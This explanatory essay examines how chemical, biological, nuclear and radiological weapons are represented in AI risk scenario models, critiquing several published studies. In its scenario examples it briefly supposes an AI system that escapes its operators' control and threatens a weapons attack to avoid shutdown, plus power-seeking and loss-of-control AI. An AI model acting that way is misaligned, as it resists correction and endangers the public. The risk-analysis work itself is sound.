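# Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in AI risk scenario analysis

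## What the weapons categories are and how they can enter a scenario

The term weapons of mass destruction (WMD) covers nuclear, biological, chemical and, usually, radiological weapons. These weapons matter to people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system might help someone make or use one, and because some of the states that compete hardest over AI already have nuclear arsenals. Much of this research uses scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of ways the future could go, and whoever writes a set of scenarios has to decide where the weapons belong in it. That decision limits what anyone can conclude from the set, because a single entry marked "WMD" can cover a standoff between nuclear powers, a poisoning in one city and a worldwide epidemic.

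### The categories and the collective term

The standard definition of WMD dates from 1948, when the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments needed to distinguish conventional arms from all other weapons. The definition, as the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) quotes it in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to these. The named kinds count as WMD regardless of how much harm a particular weapon does, but a new kind counts only if its destructive effect is comparable. The commission included radioactive material weapons although nobody had one, and UNODA still knew of no producer in 1990.

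A nuclear weapon is a device that releases nuclear energy in an uncontrolled way and is suitable for war. This definition closely follows Article 5 of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)*, a regional ban whose text the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes. The missile or aircraft that carries the device does not count as part of the weapon if it can be separated from the device. The treaty's preamble also recalls a General Assembly resolution against "nuclear weapons and weapons of mass destruction of every type", a phrase that names nuclear weapons separately from the broader category.

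A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical that someone intends to use to kill, injure or incapacitate, along with the munitions and equipment made for that use. According to *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention covers every toxic chemical and its precursors unless the holder has them for a permitted purpose and in amounts that fit that purpose. The same drum of chemicals can therefore be an industrial supply or a weapon, depending on its owner's plans. In a scenario, whether a state has chemical weapons thus depends partly on what it intends to do, unlike whether it has nuclear weapons.

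A biological weapon spreads disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. According to UNODA's *Biological weapons*, it generally consists of an agent and a means of delivery. If the disease is contagious, the harm can spread beyond the country under attack. Toxins are poisons that living organisms produce. The OPCW counts them as both chemical and biological weapons, and the treaties on both kinds prohibit them. A scenario model that counts chemical and biological attacks separately needs a rule for toxins, or it could count the same attack twice.

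Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The usual example is the dirty bomb, which combines a conventional explosive with radioactive material.

AI policy and emergency planning mostly use another label for the same group, CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The UN's counter-terrorism officials use it too, as the heading of the United Nations' *Chemical biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism* shows. Unlike "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD), CBRN doesn't imply harm on a large scale, which suits emergency planners because they have to prepare for small releases as well as large ones. Radiological material fits awkwardly under WMD, and UN practice reflects this. In *Weapons of mass destruction*, UNODA describes its field as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and omits the radioactive weapons that the 1948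 commission had listed. The Security Council named the same three categories in resolution 1540 (2004), when it forbade states to support non-state actors who seek such weapons.

Scenario writers can usually leave radiological weapons without a scenario of their own because their physical effects are limited. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, expects that most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or cause severe illness, and that the explosive would do more harm than the radioactive material. It says a nuclear explosion would be millions of times more powerful, with a radioactive cloud that could spread over thousands of square miles, while radiation from a dirty bomb might spread over a few blocks or miles. The NRC calls the dirty bomb a "weapon of mass disruption". This estimate can't be checked against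 real use, since nobody has ever detonated a dirty bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. In a set of scenarios that sorts futures by mass death, a world with a radiological attack would look much like the same world without one. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study of AI and WMD for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, gives separate treatment to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but not to radiological ones. That omission would be a mistake in a study of public panic or the cost of cleaning up a city centre, since the NRC does expect those harms.

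Governments can also stretch the term "weapon of mass destruction" in ways that would make a scenario question useless. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that put illicit fentanyl, an opioid drug, in the same class as nuclear and chemical weapons. *Trump says classifying fentanyl as 'weapon of mass destruction'* (Vanguard, 2025) reports that the order describes the drug as "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". Trump spoke of 200,000 to 300,000 deaths a year, but the article gives an official estimate of about 80,000 overdose deaths in the United States in 2024, about 48,000 of them from synthetic opioids. These deaths come from many separate overdoses and involve no attack in the ordinary sense. Yet an analyst who used the order's definition to ask whether a weapon of mass destruction will kill thousands of Americans by 2035 would already know that the answer is yes.

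### What scenario analysis is for

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, brought the word "scenario" into planning in the 1950s through military studies. He used it to mean a description of one plausible future, detailed enough for a planner to see what problems that future would bring. A forecaster says what will happen, or how likely it is, and can later be proved wrong, whereas someone writing a scenario claims only that things could go this way and that the parts of the story fit together. Scenarios are useful mainly when there are several, because planners who had prepared for one expected future find out which of their plans would fail in another.

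The difference between forecasts and scenarios matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of nuclear use over some period at one in a hundred. A scenario writer with the same beliefs may still include it in one story in four, because a plan that ignores nuclear use could fail very badly. Planners call such unlikely but momentous events wild cards. Because scenarios are chosen this way, you can't infer an event's probability from how many of them include it. If half the stories in a study contain a biological attack, that shows only that the writers thought such attacks were worth considering.

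In practice researchers mix the two activities. Bajema and Zarka wanted to study near-term developments and avoid "speculative scenario building", because they were writing for policymakers who have to rank threats and allocate resources. Few historical cases or datasets exist on AI and these weapons, so their team relied heavily on expert judgement. It reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists and surveyed them on how AI might affect each stage of weapons development. It then held a workshop in which experts used forecasting techniques to imagine plausible near-term scenarios. Scenarios that stay close to the present and start from what specialists expect can still help officials decide which threats to put first.

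The more systematic scenario studies build scenarios from dimensions, which are questions on which the futures differ. Each possible answer is called a state. A configuration combines one state from every dimension and gives the basic outline of a scenario. The smallest useful model has two dimensions with two states each, which gives a two-by-two grid. In the made-up example below, the dimensions are how fast AI advances and who controls the most capable systems.

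| | A few organisations control the most capable AI | Many actors control highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advances slowly** | Regulators deal with a handful of firms and have time to learn from mistakes. | AI spreads much as ordinary software did, and institutions adapt along the way. |
| **AI advances quickly** | One firm or state gains a long lead, and its rivals look for ways to stop it. | Powerful systems reach many users before anyone has worked out safeguards. |

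Each cell is a configuration. Published models often have more dimensions, so they need a procedure such as general morphological analysis to handle the combinations, but the logic is the same. The grid works because its states exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so a given future belongs in one cell on any reasonable reading. If two analysts kept putting the same future in different cells, the problem would be with the questions.

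### Background, means and outcome

The grid does not include weapons. Because a weapon can have three different roles in an AI scenario, adding a third yes-or-no question, "Are weapons of mass destruction used?", would fail the test that the other two questions pass.

A weapons category can be a background condition in a scenario. UNODA writes that the dangers of nuclear weapons "arise from their very existence", and so does their influence. Take the cell where AI advances quickly and a few organisations control it, and suppose one state is close to a decisive lead. A nuclear-armed rival makes clear that it will not accept the result, and the leading state slows its programme. The arsenal has determined the outcome without being used. Nuclear weapons exist in all four cells of the grid, so in this role they may not need a dimension, and an analyst can write them into the premises. They need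 their own dimension only if the background could plausibly vary, for instance if some futures have many more nuclear-armed states than others.

A weapon can also be a means that a person, a group or an AI system uses for a purpose. In the cell where AI advances quickly and many actors have it, a small extremist group might use an AI system to get further towards a biological weapon than its members could have got alone. In another scenario, an AI system that has escaped its operators' control threatens an attack to keep them from shutting it down. Bajema and Zarka mostly discuss weapons as a means, asking whether AI could let new actors, including terrorist groups, pursue capabilities that only states used to have. They also insist that greater capability does not by itself lead anyone to build or use a weapon, which scenario writers can easily overlook. The actor must also want to, and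 must still solve the problems of delivery and control after acquiring the dangerous material. A scenario that treats the weapon as a means therefore needs an actor with a motive and some account of how the actor overcame those obstacles.

A weapon's effect can also be the outcome that the analysis is meant to help avoid. Suppose that AI advances slowly and spreads widely, and that two nuclear-armed states come to rely on automated warning systems. During a border crisis, one system misclassifies an exercise as an attack, and a nuclear exchange follows, although nobody set out to cause a catastrophe. The analyst is interested in the deaths and in which configurations make them more likely. Unlike the pace of AI progress, the outcome is what the analyst hopes to explain using the other dimensions.

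Because weapons can play any of the three roles, "weapons are used" has no settled meaning. Whether the events below count as use depends on how the phrase is read.

| Event | Did the weapon shape events by existing? | Did someone use it as a means? | Did mass death result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear threat makes a rival slow its AI programme | Yes | Only as a threat | No |
| A group attempts a biological attack with AI help and fails | No | Yes | No |
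| A false alarm sets off a nuclear exchange | Yes | Yes, in error | Yes |
| A pathogen escapes from a weapons laboratory and starts an epidemic | No | No | Yes |

An analyst concerned with deaths would mark the failed attack "no", while a colleague who studies terrorism would mark it "yes" because a group that has tried once may try again. Their answers would be reversed for the laboratory accident. Neither is mistaken, because they are using the same label to answer different questions.

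With biological weapons, even the people in the scenario may not know whether an attack has happened. UNODA warns that it would be hard to tell whether a suspicious outbreak was natural, accidental, or caused by sabotage or a deliberate attack, and notes that governments in the twentieth century faced false accusations of using biological weapons. A scenario could coherently include a natural epidemic, a false accusation and a war. A yes-or-no question about weapons use would not capture the fear of a biological weapon that drives the plot.

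Nuclear weapons can fill all three roles in a scenario, as background, as a means or as the harm done, since several states hold arsenals openly. Chemical and biological weapons fit the background role less well. Treaties ban their possession, so a state that kept them would have to hide them, which makes open deterrence difficult. They enter AI scenarios more naturally as a means or through the harm they do. This difference is one reason to doubt that a single question can cover all three kinds of weapon, though it does not settle how many questions there should be. An analyst might use a single weapons dimension, with its role stated, to keep the model small. Giving each kind of weapon its own dimension would make the answers clearer but the model larger. An analyst might also use no weapons dimension, and put the arsenals in the premises, an AI-assisted attack under the misuse of AI, and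 the deaths among the results. The choice depends on how much each option hides and how much work it adds.

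## How adding a weapons dimension changes a scenario model

If a scenario model has a fixed list of dimensions and states, an analyst can count how much work each way of including weapons would add. The usual way to build such a model is general morphological analysis, which the Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) traces the method's spread from engineering design to policy analysis. Zwicky worked by hand, but Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society has run many such studies with computer support since the 1990s and has written out the procedure in detail.

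### From a question to a list of configurations

The analyst starts by stating the problem, and the wording can determine in advance whether weapons matter. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) used the method to imagine Earth a thousand years from now, so that astronomers would know what traces of technology to look for on other planets. It considered only societies that still function when someone observes them, which ruled out human extinction. None of its ten scenarios could therefore include a war or an engineered epidemic that killed everyone, whichever dimensions it used. The restriction suited the paper's purpose, but in a study of AI risk it would exclude the worst outcomes from the start.

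The analyst next defines the dimensions and their states. The earlier grid's two dimensions were how fast AI advances and who controls the most capable systems. To add biological attacks by a non-state group as another dimension, the analyst might start with two states: no attack happens, or the group attacks with the help of its own copy of the most capable AI. These states exclude one another but don't cover every possibility, because the group could also attack without such a copy. The analyst therefore needs a third state. Ritchey's software similarly requires the analyst to add a state such as "none of the above" if no state in a dimension fits some part of the model.

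The analyst then combines one state from every dimension in every possible way. The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of states, so the enlarged grid has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives the example of seven dimensions with six states each, which produce 279,936 configurations. That is too many to read through, so the analyst needs a way to discard most of them without checking each one.

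### The pairwise consistency check

In the pairwise consistency check, known in the literature as cross-consistency assessment, the analyst looks for pairs of states that can't both be true and removes every configuration that contains such a pair. In the example, "only a few organisations can run the most capable AI" conflicts with "an outside group runs its own copy". This conflict rules out two of the 12 configurations, one with slow AI progress and one with fast.

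To count the pairs, you multiply the numbers of states in every two dimensions and add up the results. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) works through a model of how well Swedish rescue services are prepared for accidents with hazardous materials. Its five dimensions have 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 states, which makes 768 configurations but only 144 pairs. Nine dimensions of four states each make 262,144 configurations and 576 pairs. Checking pairs saves work only in larger models. The weapons example has 12 configurations and 16 pairs, so an analyst would do better to read the 12 configurations.

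Ritchey distinguishes logical, empirical and normative reasons for striking out a pair. The middle column of the table gives examples from his projects, and the right column applies the same distinctions to weapons.

| Reason for striking out a pair | Ritchey's example | A weapons example |
|---|---|---|
| The two states contradict each other | Sweden builds bomb shelters only in its largest cities, and everyone gets the same shelter quality | Only a few organisations can run the most capable AI, and an outside group runs its own copy |
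| Experience suggests they can't occur together | The hazard is an earthquake, and the strategy is to prevent it from happening | A group has no access to a laboratory, and it produces a biological weapon |
| The group finds the combination unacceptable | A rescue service gets specialised equipment without the training to use it | A government lets AI launch nuclear weapons, and no human can overrule it |

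Only a logical contradiction rules out a future permanently. Empirical exclusions may stop holding when the facts change. Ritchey writes, for example, that earthquakes cannot "yet" be prevented, and a judgement that AI can't help with some part of weapons work would need a date for the same reason. Normative exclusions make sense when a rescue service is choosing how to organise itself, but they would defeat the purpose of a study of catastrophic risk, because they would remove the unacceptable futures that the analyst wants to avoid.

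Implausible combinations cause more trouble in practice, because a group in a workshop can easily treat "I can't see that happening" as "that can't happen". Zwicky rated combinations only as possible or impossible, while Ritchey adds a middle mark for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far-fetched. Yet Ritchey's 2022 overview includes relationships that the group judges "highly improbable or implausible" among the grounds for exclusion, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues also removed unlikely combinations along with impossible ones. This is a bad practice for weapons scenarios because it can remove wild cards. For example, a group might exclude the pairing of "AI advances slowly" with "an outside group attacks with its own copy of the most capable AI" because it assumes that slow progress would leave AI too weak to help. The model would then lose the future in which a modest system turns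 out to be enough. Using the middle mark would keep that future in the model and record the group's doubt about it.

Before judging pairs of states, the group can ask whether two dimensions constrain each other. Ritchey calls them connected if at least one state in one dimension is incompatible with a state in the other. If they aren't connected, the group can skip all the pairs between them. He warns against imagining connections. For example, who controls AI might affect the chance of a biological attack only by changing how many people can use capable systems. If the model already has a dimension for access, adding a direct constraint between control and attacks would count the same effect twice and could rule out possible futures.

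The pairwise check can also miss combinations of three states that are compatible two by two but impossible together. For example, any two of "a biological attack happens", "no government attacks anyone" and "no group outside government is able to attack" can hold, but all three can't unless an AI system carries out the attack on its own initiative. The check would let this combination through, and someone would have to catch it by reading the configuration. The check can also establish that a biological attack and a nuclear strike may occur in the same future, but it can't record whether either provoked the other, so an analyst who cares about knock-on effects has to add them later.

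According to Ritchey's overview, the check typically removes 90 or even 99 percent of configurations. According to his earlier paper, models of the distant future often lose far fewer, because it is hard to exclude much with confidence. The analyst then groups the remaining configurations into a few scenarios. With suitable software, the analyst can also fix some states and see which others remain possible. If the model has a weapons dimension, the analyst could fix "biological attack" and see which kinds of AI progress and control are compatible with it.

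### A model of AI futures without a weapons dimension

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied a variant of this method to AI in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They worked at the National Intelligence University, which trains staff for US intelligence agencies. After consulting specialists and reading widely in AI research, they chose 14 dimensions. Several describe the technology: how capable and general AI becomes, how abruptly it improves, how widely it spreads, when it arrives, what speeds it up, and whether today's methods are enough. Others cover competition between developers, the dominant class of risk, the main technical danger, safety techniques, company safety standards and international governance. The last two are who develops advanced AI first and in which region.

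Morphological studies normally rely on one small group of experts. Kilian and colleagues thought advanced AI was too disputed for that, so they ran an anonymous survey instead. They approached universities, AI companies, organisations that study existential risk, online forums and a conference. Respondents rated each state separately for its likelihood and for its impact on society and security. The survey received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact. Kilian and colleagues suggest that many technical experts were uncomfortable with the speculation the impact questions required. They also acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample.

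The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for three central dimensions. "Advanced AI" here means a system that can do most of the cognitive tasks a human can.

| Dimension | State | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until advanced AI | Under 20 years | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| | 20 to 40 years | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| | Over 40 years | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| How widely it spreads | One laboratory or government programme | 0.38 | 0.75 |
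| | Leading companies in several countries | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| | Widely available | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| How abruptly it improves | Slowly | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| | Moderately fast, in open competition | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| | Moderately fast, taking society by surprise | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| | Within minutes to days | 0.45 | 0.88 |

Respondents gave high impact scores to sudden and concentrated progress but thought it less likely than a contest among several companies. They worried more about AI systems that seek power or influence, which scored 0.65 for likelihood and 0.84 for impact. The timelines reflect opinion in 2022 and are weak evidence of what experts expect now.

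The paper next paired the states and averaged their scores. A human-level AI (0.74 for impact, 0.51 for likelihood) paired with moderately fast, competitive progress (0.50 and 0.55) received about 0.6 for impact and 0.53 for likelihood. The paper also calculated how strongly the scores moved together and drew the links as a network, which split into two communities. One had fast progress, short timelines, an arms race and weak governance, and the other had slower progress, wider spread, cooperation and stronger governance. Finally, the paper used k-means clustering, in which the analyst chooses the number of groups and a program sorts the points so that each lies near the average of its group. This produced four groups of pairs, which became four scenarios.

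In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic, AI remains weak for more than 40 years, and cyberattacks are the main danger. In "Accelerating Change", a few technology companies gain power at the expense of states, faster than institutions can cope. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", many limited AI systems interact across networks and become hard to control. In "Emergence", the most severe scenario, a non-Western state is in an AI arms race, companies are nationalised or work for the military, and AI capability jumps suddenly within 20 years.

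None of the four narratives mentions a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and the appendix that defines the states has no weapons dimension. The closest dimension is the dominant class of risk. Its states are misuse, defined through cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance; failures of AI systems that control important infrastructure; and structural risk, which includes military escalation. An AI-assisted biological attack would presumably count as misuse, although the definition doesn't mention one. A nuclear exchange after a false alarm could count as a failure or as structural risk. Someone who read only the results could not tell whether either event had happened.

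The paper discusses nuclear weapons, but its futures do not differ on them. The introduction warns that AI in the systems around nuclear forces could weaken trust in deterrence, and the discussion imagines an AI system that destabilises a nuclear weapons system while pursuing some other goal. Nuclear inspections also serve as a model for strong AI governance. The gap is most noticeable in "Emergence", which describes an AI arms race but leaves open whether a nuclear-armed rival steps in to stop the leader.

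### Why averaged scores can't replace the check

A survey has advantages over a workshop because it reaches people who disagree and prevents a single confident participant from dominating the result. However, Kilian and colleagues asked about states one at a time, and information about each state on its own cannot show whether two states are consistent, meaning that both can hold at once.

The study defines "low" capability as only marginal progress beyond current AI systems. It defines the most abrupt kind of improvement as an AI at roughly human level turning itself into a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. These contradict each other, so every configuration with both should be excluded. But the abrupt jump has a likelihood of 0.45, so averaging the two likelihoods would give the pair a score of 0.225 even if every respondent had rated low capability at zero.

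Averaging also fails for compatible pairs. The chance that two things both happen can't exceed the chance of the less likely one, but an average is always higher than the smaller number unless the two are equal. The scores don't seem to be meant as probabilities, since the likelihoods of the three timelines, which are supposed to exclude one another, add up to 1.51. They are ratings of how plausible each state seems. An average of two such ratings may indicate how plausible people find the parts of a scenario, but not how likely the scenario is or whether it makes sense.

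Correlations between conditions don't show which combinations are impossible. Kilian and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the most abrupt improvement in AI and a timeline of more than 40 years. People may find that combination odd, but it is logically possible, since AI could make little progress for 45 years and then leap ahead in a week.

The study does describe a consistency check, and reports that 1,120 pairs remained after the authors controlled for redundancy and inconsistency. That number seems too high for a demanding check. The 14 dimensions in the appendix yield only 981 pairs of states from different dimensions. Counting the appendix's three "superintelligence scenarios" as a fifteenth dimension raises the total to 1,119. The authors seem to have removed pairs within the same dimension and almost nothing else. Their one example of an inconsistent pair, a state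 matched with itself, also suggests this.

Adding weapons to this model would also create a clustering problem, because k-means groups pairs by their scores, not their content. Respondents would probably rate nuclear use as very high in impact and fairly low in likelihood, much as they rated sudden progress in a single laboratory. The program would then tend to put nuclear use into "Emergence", even if nobody had a reason to connect the two. A reader might take the result as a finding that sudden AI progress leads to nuclear war.

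Kilian and colleagues could have kept the survey and still asked about pairs. Each of the 79 respondents would judge about 12 of the 981 pairs, or 37 if three people judged every pair. Ritchey insists that a group write down the reason for every judgement that isn't obvious, so many respondents would need to explain their answers. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, though not obviously more than asking them to imagine the effects of superintelligence, as in the original survey.

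### What one or several weapons dimensions would cost

The study is a convenient base for calculating how much a weapons dimension would enlarge a scenario model. Four of its dimensions have four states and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 configurations, the total Kilian and colleagues report. That makes 46 states, although the paper mostly gives the number as 47 and in places as 42. One well-chosen judgement can remove many configurations. For example, ruling out the combination of low capability and the abrupt jump removes 944,784, a sixteenth of the total.

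A new dimension multiplies the number of configurations by the number of states it has, and each new state must be judged against every state already in the model. With 46 existing states, a yes-or-no dimension therefore doubles the configurations but adds only 92 pairs to judge (2 × 46). Kilian and colleagues did not calculate the totals below, which are derived from the appendix.

| Weapons in the model | Configurations | Pairs to judge |
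|---|---|---|
| No weapons dimension | 15,116,544 | 981 |
| One dimension: weapons used, yes or no | 30,233,088 | 1,073 |
| One dimension: none, chemical, biological or nuclear | 60,466,176 | 1,165 |
| Three dimensions: chemical, biological and nuclear, each yes or no | 120,932,352 | 1,269 |

Using three separate weapons dimensions multiplies the number of configurations by eight but raises the number of judgements by less than a third. If a group needs two minutes for each pair, the original model takes about 33 hours of discussion and the three weapons dimensions add just under ten. That is a noticeable addition to a workshop, but hardly a decisive argument against separating the categories. Grouping the configurations that remain after the check is a larger burden. Even if the check removed 99 percent of configurations, about 1.2 million would remain in the largest model and about 150,000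 in the original, so the analyst would need a sensible way to group them in either case.

Separate yes-or-no questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons have eight possible combinations of answers: no weapon, one of the three, two of the three, or all of them. A single yes-or-no dimension lumps seven of these together as "yes". The dimension with four states distinguishes no weapon and each weapon alone, but it can't represent the four combinations that involve more than one kind of weapon, which make up half of the 120,932,352 configurations. If a country answered a biological attack with a nuclear strike, the analyst would have to class that future as either biological or nuclear. The analyst could choose whichever weapon does more harm, much as Kilian and colleagues ask for the "dominant" class of risk, but the model would then show a nuclear war without the attack that led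 to it.

Listing all eight combinations as the states of a single dimension would avoid this. The model would have the same 120,932,352 configurations but need 1,349 judgements instead of 1,269, because the group has to compare every combination with each of the 46 other states. In return, the group can judge a combination in a way that doesn't follow from its judgements of the parts. Ritchey also allows dimensions whose states do not exclude one another, so a single configuration can include several of them. A weapons dimension of this kind could also show combined use, but the analyst would have to count its combinations when calculating the size of the model.

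All these figures assume that the new judgements exclude some pairs, which depends on how the analyst defines the dimension. Suppose it has only two states, "nuclear weapon used" and "nuclear weapon not used". None of the 46 states in the study logically excludes nuclear use or guarantees it. Governments can fight a nuclear war while AI progress is stalled, and an accident can happen during close cooperation. All 92 new pairs would pass, the model would double in size, and fixing "nuclear weapon used" would not rule out any AI futures. In Ritchey's terms, the dimension would have no connection to the others. The analyst could learn as much by writing each scenario twice, once with a nuclear war and once without.

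A dimension for biological attacks in which AI gave the attackers essential help would affect the model differently, because the weapon would be a means of attack whose use depends on what AI can do. A group might decide that such an attack can't occur if AI stays at the study's "low" level of capability. Excluding that pair would remove 3,779,136 of the model's 30,233,088 configurations, or one eighth. Because the exclusion would be empirical, the group would need evidence that "low" systems, roughly those of 2022, could not provide essential help. Without that evidence, the pair should get Ritchey's middle mark and stay in the model.

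## How published AI scenario studies represent these weapons

Published studies of AI futures differ in whether and how they categorize chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The 14-dimension model by Kilian and colleagues has no weapons dimension. Neither does *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures that the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote so that departments could test their policies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) groups all the weapons in one CBRN category. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) has a class for AI and biology but none for chemical or nuclear weapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates biological and chemical misuse from military escalation.

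A weapon can also be a means within a scenario about something else, such as a war or an AI system that escapes human control. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report from the Center on Long-Term Risk, sorts weapons by the setting in which people use them. The table shows how each study would classify three events. Some entries apply a study's definitions to an event that the study does not cover.

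| Study | Treatment of weapons | Terrorists release a pathogen with AI help | An AI system outside human control releases one | A false alarm starts a nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | No weapons dimension | Low security score | Low security score | Low score on security or global cooperation |
| Chin | One merged category | CBRN | Sudden loss of control | Geopolitical risk, at best |
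| Mengesha and colleagues | Separate class for biology only | AI and biology | Loss of control | No clear place |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Two separate classes | Biological and chemical misuse | No single class | Military escalation |
| Martin | Means, sorted by setting | Decay | Outside the study's scope | War |

Four of the five studies put a biological attack in a different category, or exclude it, if an AI system carries it out instead of a person. The category names are therefore a poor guide to how much attention a study gives to biological weapons.

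### Scenario sets without a weapons dimension

GO-Science drew up its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, before that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK, and later published it as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). Using a form of morphological analysis, the team chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics) and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It then tested the outcomes against one another and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. They could judge diversity only on the five uncertainties, so two futures that differed only in whether a nuclear war broke out would have counted as the same one.

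The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, because GO-Science made AI's effect on jobs a separate one, and it scores each future from 1 to 5 on all six. Weapons can fall under two of them. "Security" covers whether AI stays controllable and how effectively malicious actors exploit it, and "global cooperation" covers whether competition and militarisation make conflict worse. The narratives mostly refer to "dual-use" scientific capabilities, which the glossary defines as abilities that have useful purposes but that people could also use for harm, including to develop chemical or biological weapons.

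Under that definition, these weapons feature in two very different scenarios. In "Open Frontier", AI progress slows, but the models that anyone can download come close to the best, and malicious actors could still exploit their scientific abilities to cause serious harm. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task and a few organisations control it, but even unsophisticated attackers could do severe damage if they got access. "Open Frontier" scores 1 for capability and "Take-Off" scores 5, though even a score of 1 means systems well beyond those of 2026.

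The security score combines control over AI with misuse by people, so it hides some differences in misuse between scenarios. "Transformation Economy" gets 4 out of 5 because its AI systems generally do what their operators intend, yet serious malicious use persists and downloadable models still give attackers significant uplift. "Slow Burn" also gets a 4, but its defences generally keep pace with attacks. An analyst who used the security score to judge the danger of biological attack would treat these two worlds as equally safe.

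The question of how AI misuse would affect people also moved between editions, from the level and distribution of use in 2023 to security in 2026. Comparing the two editions score by score would therefore not show whether the outlook for misuse has worsened.

GO-Science has a good reason for leaving out such detail, since it wants one set of futures that every department can adapt. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, took three of the five futures, treated highly capable AI as given and reinterpreted the other uncertainties for health care. A biosecurity team could do the same. GO-Science also recommends testing plans against shocks, including events that nobody expects. An official could test plans against a biological attack, a chemical attack and a nuclear crisis in each of the five futures, for a total of 15 exercises, without adding a new dimension. But whoever runs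 an exercise decides when the shock arrives, so the exercises can't show which futures make an attack more likely.

### One category for all the weapons

Chin examines six catastrophic risks from AI: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin profiles each risk on seven dimensions, which point to countermeasures, such as checks on customers where the harm is intentional. These dimensions describe risks Chin has already chosen, whereas those of a morphological model are combined to generate scenarios. The table gives three of the profiles.

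| Dimension | Question | CBRN | Sudden loss of control | Geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause the harm? | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the harm come from AI's abilities or its failures? | Abilities | Abilities | Variable |
| Entity | Do humans or AI systems cause it? | Humans | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause it, or do several interact? | One | One | Variable |
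| Linearity | Is there a simple chain of causes, or are there feedback loops? | Simple chain | Simple chain | Feedback loops |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved or spill over to others? | Stays | Stays | Spills over |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one? | Direct | Direct | Consequence |

Chin's CBRN profile describes a person who uses a capable AI system to carry out an attack. The profile fits terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, and it shows that the same safeguards, such as detecting malicious users, may help against both. It does not fit a nuclear exchange after a false alarm, where an AI failure sets off an exchange that nobody intends and several parties make it worse by reacting to one another. That scenario differs from the profile in intent, competency, polarity and linearity. A cyberattack differs from the profile only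 in that either humans or AI systems might carry it out. By Chin's measures, biological terrorism has more in common with cyberattacks than with accidental nuclear war.

Nuclear weapons are named in the CBRN category, but the geopolitical risk category is a closer match for how a nuclear war might start. In that category, a race to develop AI raises tensions until almost any event could trigger a war. The category includes little about weapons, however. Chin compares the race to the Cold War, which the paper treats as an ideological contest that fed proxy wars, without discussing the nuclear arsenals. Someone who planned only from the CBRN category would try to restrict what AI models can do and who can use them, but neither measure would stop a military warning system from mistaking an exercise for an attack.

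Chin adds a pathway model to each profile that traces the risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For CBRN, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Although CBRN includes four kinds of weapon, the detailed flowchart covers only biological ones. In it, a developer releases an AI tool for biological design, a malicious actor uses it to help make and release a biological agent, and people die. Governments and developers can intervene early, by limiting what the tool can do, or late, by making a pandemic less likely or less severe. Pandemic measures don't protect against a nuclear explosion, so the flowchart supports conclusions only about biological weapons.

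Two of Chin's choices make even the biological case hard to use. First, Chin's profile treats the harm as mostly confined to those involved in the activity, yet a contagious disease would kill people with no connection to the attacker or the AI tool. Chin does acknowledge that the dimensions are subjective. Second, the historical precedent is small. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others, while Chin's example of a catastrophe is several million deaths. The letters show that a skilled person with a good laboratory can carry out a biological attack, but not that such an attack could kill millions.

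### A separate class for AI and biology

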